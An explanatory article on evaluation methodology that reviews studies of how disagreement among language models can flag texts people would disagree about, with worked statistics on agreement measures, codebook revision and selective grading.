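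The two experts would have to record their choices before discussing them. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger report that kappa between Nahum and colleagues' experts was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the labels were much less open to dispute than they were. It would also help to choose a second expert with a different background, since two people with the same training could share a bias, as the three coders may have. At least one expert should also code some of the messages before seeing anyone else's codes, to find errors that a comparison cannot reveal.

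## Disagreement among models as a sign that people would disagree

Asking a second expert about every item would cost too much, so evaluators need a way to find the items where a second opinion matters most. Disagreement among models may help, because an item that models label differently is probably not straightforward. Models that give the same label may still share a mistake.

### Texts that divide models also divide people

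In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean took one yes/no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. They drew 100 texts per study, and 13 models and the three researchers each labelled every text independently, using the same codebook (the written instructions that define each label).

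The researchers measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity. If a share p of the models answers "yes" to a text, this is

2p(1 − p),

which is 0 when all 13 agree, 0.26 when two dissent and almost 0.5 when they split seven to six. In the seven studies where the human coders were more consistent, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. The figures for the other seven studies were almost the same, at 0.085 and 0.239. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful signal but an incomplete one, since an average of 0.25 means that the models largely agreed on many of the texts that divided people.

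For two of the studies, five political scientists who specialise in the topics each labelled 20 texts: the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. These are extreme cases from a small sample, so neither figure describes a typical text.

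The drop to 60% means the experts disagree too much to settle whether the models' majority or minority is correct. It doesn't prove that the texts are ambiguous, because people and models would also split on the same texts if each text had one right label that was hard to find.

A further experiment gives better evidence of ambiguity. The codebook was unclear for one question, which asked whether advisers in Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. When the researchers wrote clearer rules and everyone labelled the same texts again, alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The people had an advantage because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. But most of the recent models also agreed with the people more often, which suggests that the old instructions had caused much of the disagreement. Higher agreement does not by itself make the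 labels more valid, though.

Sometimes disagreement comes from one model's mistakes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used two models to decide which research papers were relevant to AI ethics or safety. In 34 cases where they disagreed, the same model matched the human review 29 times. If the papers were ambiguous, the split would probably have been more even, although reviewers who shared one model's reading of the definitions would also agree with it consistently. An evaluator can't tell from the models' votes alone whether to correct a label, replace a grader or rewrite the instructions.

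### Can models replace human coders?

Nakamura and colleagues make the stronger claim that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders. In the seven more reliable studies, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest. In the other seven studies, the figures were 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models. The researchers conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer human coders.

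The comparison is easier for the models than it would be in most research projects, because the three people had no training and did not discuss difficult cases. Trained coders often develop a shared interpretation, as those who coded teachers' messages seem to have done. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, also helped write the codebooks. However, the result held in two more studies with their original codebooks and several original coders. In one, alpha with the original coders was about 0.44 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.45 among the coders.

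Coders can agree equally often and still produce different findings, which is a more basic problem. Suppose two people and a model label 100 texts.

| Number of texts | First person | Second person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | no | yes |
| 30 | no | no | no |

Each pair agrees on 80 texts. The model disagrees with each person more often on texts that divide the people (10 of 20) than on the rest (10 of 80), so it would look equivalent to a person by both of the researchers' main tests. But it answers "yes" to 70% of the texts, and each person to 50%, so a political scientist who replaced the people with it would report a very different result. Comparing how often people and models give each label would reveal the problem.

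### Spending experts' time on disputed cases

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement to improve a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons, plus "none". Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark by entropy, which increases as votes spread over more labels. If a share p of n models chooses a label, the measure is

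−Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where the sum runs over the labels chosen. With five models, a 5–0 vote scores 0. A 3–2 vote has an entropy of 0.97, and dividing by log₂ 5 (2.32) gives 0.42. A 4–1 vote scores 0.31 and a 3–1–1 vote scores 0.59. The score is 1 if every model chooses a different label.

Two education experts then gave advice in three ways, and a model used it to revise the codebook. The experts edited revisions the model had proposed, answered questions it had generated about disputed cases, or labelled disputed remarks without seeing the models' labels and explained their choices. To test each codebook, the six models used it to label 4,032 other remarks, and the researchers compared the models' combined labels with the experts'.

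| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours, including other project work | 57.8% |

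Labelling with reasons gained 11.5 points over the initial codebook, while editing gained almost nothing. The labels that models had disputed most showed the largest improvement, with F1 rising from 0.295 to 0.568. F1 for the least disputed labels rose from 0.660 to 0.727, but these had less room to improve.

This is good evidence that experts should explain decisions on real cases instead of editing a model's text, but it doesn't show how much choosing disputed cases helped. The experts didn't label randomly chosen remarks for comparison, and labelling those might have produced much of the same gain.

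The contrast between three hours and 300 is also misleading. By the time of the experiment, the two experts had spent six months on the project and had labelled the test remarks, so their three hours of advice drew on that experience. They had also left earlier labels unchanged as their codebook evolved, which may have lowered the score of their final version. He and colleagues acknowledge that one project with two experts may not be typical.

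### Errors that the filter never sends

Like any filter based on agreement, this one misses errors that all the models share. Suppose models agree on 8,000 of 10,000 outputs, and 5% of the agreed labels are wrong. Experts could review all 2,000 disputed outputs without finding any of the 400 shared errors. Even on the political science texts where the models agreed most, the experts' labels differed from the models' about 10% of the time.

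The remedy is to have experts also check a random sample of the agreed items, labeling each one before they see the models' choice. If they check 200 and find ten errors, the error rate among agreed items is probably between 2.4% and 9%. If they check 300 and find none, it is probably below 1%. This check estimates how common shared errors are but leaves most of them uncorrected.

Nakamura and colleagues report a range instead of forcing a label on every ambiguous text. They count all ambiguous texts first as "no" and then as "yes". If 30% of texts are clearly "yes" and 15% are ambiguous, the true share lies between 30% and 45%. Disagreement among models gives a first estimate of how many texts are ambiguous, and people correct it by reading a random subset. If the first estimate were 10% but the subset implied 15%, the range would widen from 10 percentage points to 15. The basic version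 of the method assumes that every label on an unambiguous text is right, so an error shared by the models would still distort the result.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

In an earlier method, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), models choose the better of two outputs, and a grader answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set using human labels. If a cheap grader is not confident enough, the question goes to a stronger one. If no grader is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

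The method sets the threshold using items that people have already judged. It starts with a very high threshold, so that the grader answers only where it is most confident, then lowers it as long as the evidence shows that the rate of disagreement with people stays within a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the evaluator accepts a 10% risk of setting the threshold too low. If the grader contradicts people on 12 of 200 answered items, the threshold passes, because a grader with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have 12 or fewer contradictions only 3% of the time. With 16 contradictions, the threshold fails even though the observed rate is only 8%, because such a grader would have 16 or fewer 21% of the time.

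Jung and colleagues estimate a model's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree. On one dataset, this method reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. The gap still fell to 0.113 when the examples had random labels, so most of the benefit came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

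With a target of 90% agreement on a set of summaries, the system answered 55.7% of the questions and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it answered every question. Raising the target to 95% reduced the share of questions answered to 28.9%.

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* covers agreement with the majority of human annotators, averaged over the items that the system answers. Agreement could average 90% even if most of the contradictions fell on one kind of question. The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the ones people judged. It doesn't cover whether the human majority is right, and a 3–2 majority counts the same as a unanimous one.

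### One label for several defensible ratings

Guerdan and colleagues showed that reducing human ratings to one label can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong grader. This can happen when people and a grader both consider two ratings reasonable but pick different ones.

Suppose 30 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless, and everyone thinks the other 40 could reasonably be called either. When forced to choose, people call those 40 harmless. One grader labels all 60 clear comments correctly but calls the 40 toxic, so it matches the human labels 60% of the time. Another grader gets ten of the clear comments wrong but calls the 40 harmless, so it matches 90% of the time. The usual procedure would select the second grader, even though it made ten real mistakes and the first made none.

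To prevent this, Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. An evaluator could also add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The evaluator must then decide what to do with the 40 comments, because a website that removes anything a reader could reasonably find toxic needs a different rule from one that removes only clear cases.

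Disagreement among people can also make a grader look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* re-examines three sets of software engineering outputs according to how much human raters agreed on each item. The table shows alpha for one set, in which six people and GPT-4 scored how well 400 notes by programmers explained the reason for a code change.

| | All notes | Six people gave the same score | Scores differed by one point | Scores differed by two or more |
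|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notes | 100% | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| People with one another | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of the six people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 scores higher than people overall (0.75 against 0.69) and on the notes that divided them most (0.63 against 0.40), partly because it is compared with a median of six scores, which is steadier than one person's score and therefore easier to match. When people are also compared with a median (last row), they do slightly better than GPT-4 overall, and its lead on the most disputed notes shrinks to 0.06, which could be due to chance.

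Selecting items on which people disagree also lowers their measured agreement, which can make any outside grader look good. The researchers demonstrated this on summaries of computer code by replacing the grader with a person and selecting summaries on which two other raters disagreed. That person appeared to beat the two raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, more than GPT-4-turbo did (0.26 and 0.30). Conversely, when items are selected because people agreed, their alpha is 1.00 by construction, which exaggerates GPT-4's shortfall.

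Comparing agreement over all items avoids this selection problem, and treating the grader as one more rater avoids relying on the median. In all nine comparisons on the three sets, two people agreed with each other more than the grader agreed with a person. The gaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.31, and only the one for code readability could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older graders. The equivalence that Nakamura and colleagues found for yes/no labels therefore does not seem to extend to these rating scales.

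### Judging research proposals

Experts can disagree even more about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and four researchers from a group of ten in the field scored each one. At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched one another's only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

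The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Among preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 68%. Recordings of the discussions suggest that the original disagreements had different causes. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. In another 23%, the two expected different experimental results, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Discussion can correct a misreading, but well-informed researchers may still disagree because they value different things.

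The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was very confident in both scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better.

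Baig and colleagues estimate that people would score 77%. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared scores from different researchers, which they think makes the estimate slightly too low. The 77% applies only to pairs on which someone had a strong preference. Researchers had about six minutes per proposal in the first round. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

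The test leaves out the least certain preferences, so it is poorly suited to checking whether models disagree where people do. But it shows that models can fail where experts have clear preferences, and they may fail in the same way. Baig and colleagues asked both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models often focused on that anyway, and hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Models that share this bias will tend to agree on the proposal that best fits the question, whether or not an expert would prefer it.

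Unanimity would be of limited use here even if the models' errors were independent. Five models that were each right 55% of the time would all agree on about 7% of pairs. They would be right on 73% of those, which is below the 77% estimated for people on the whole test.
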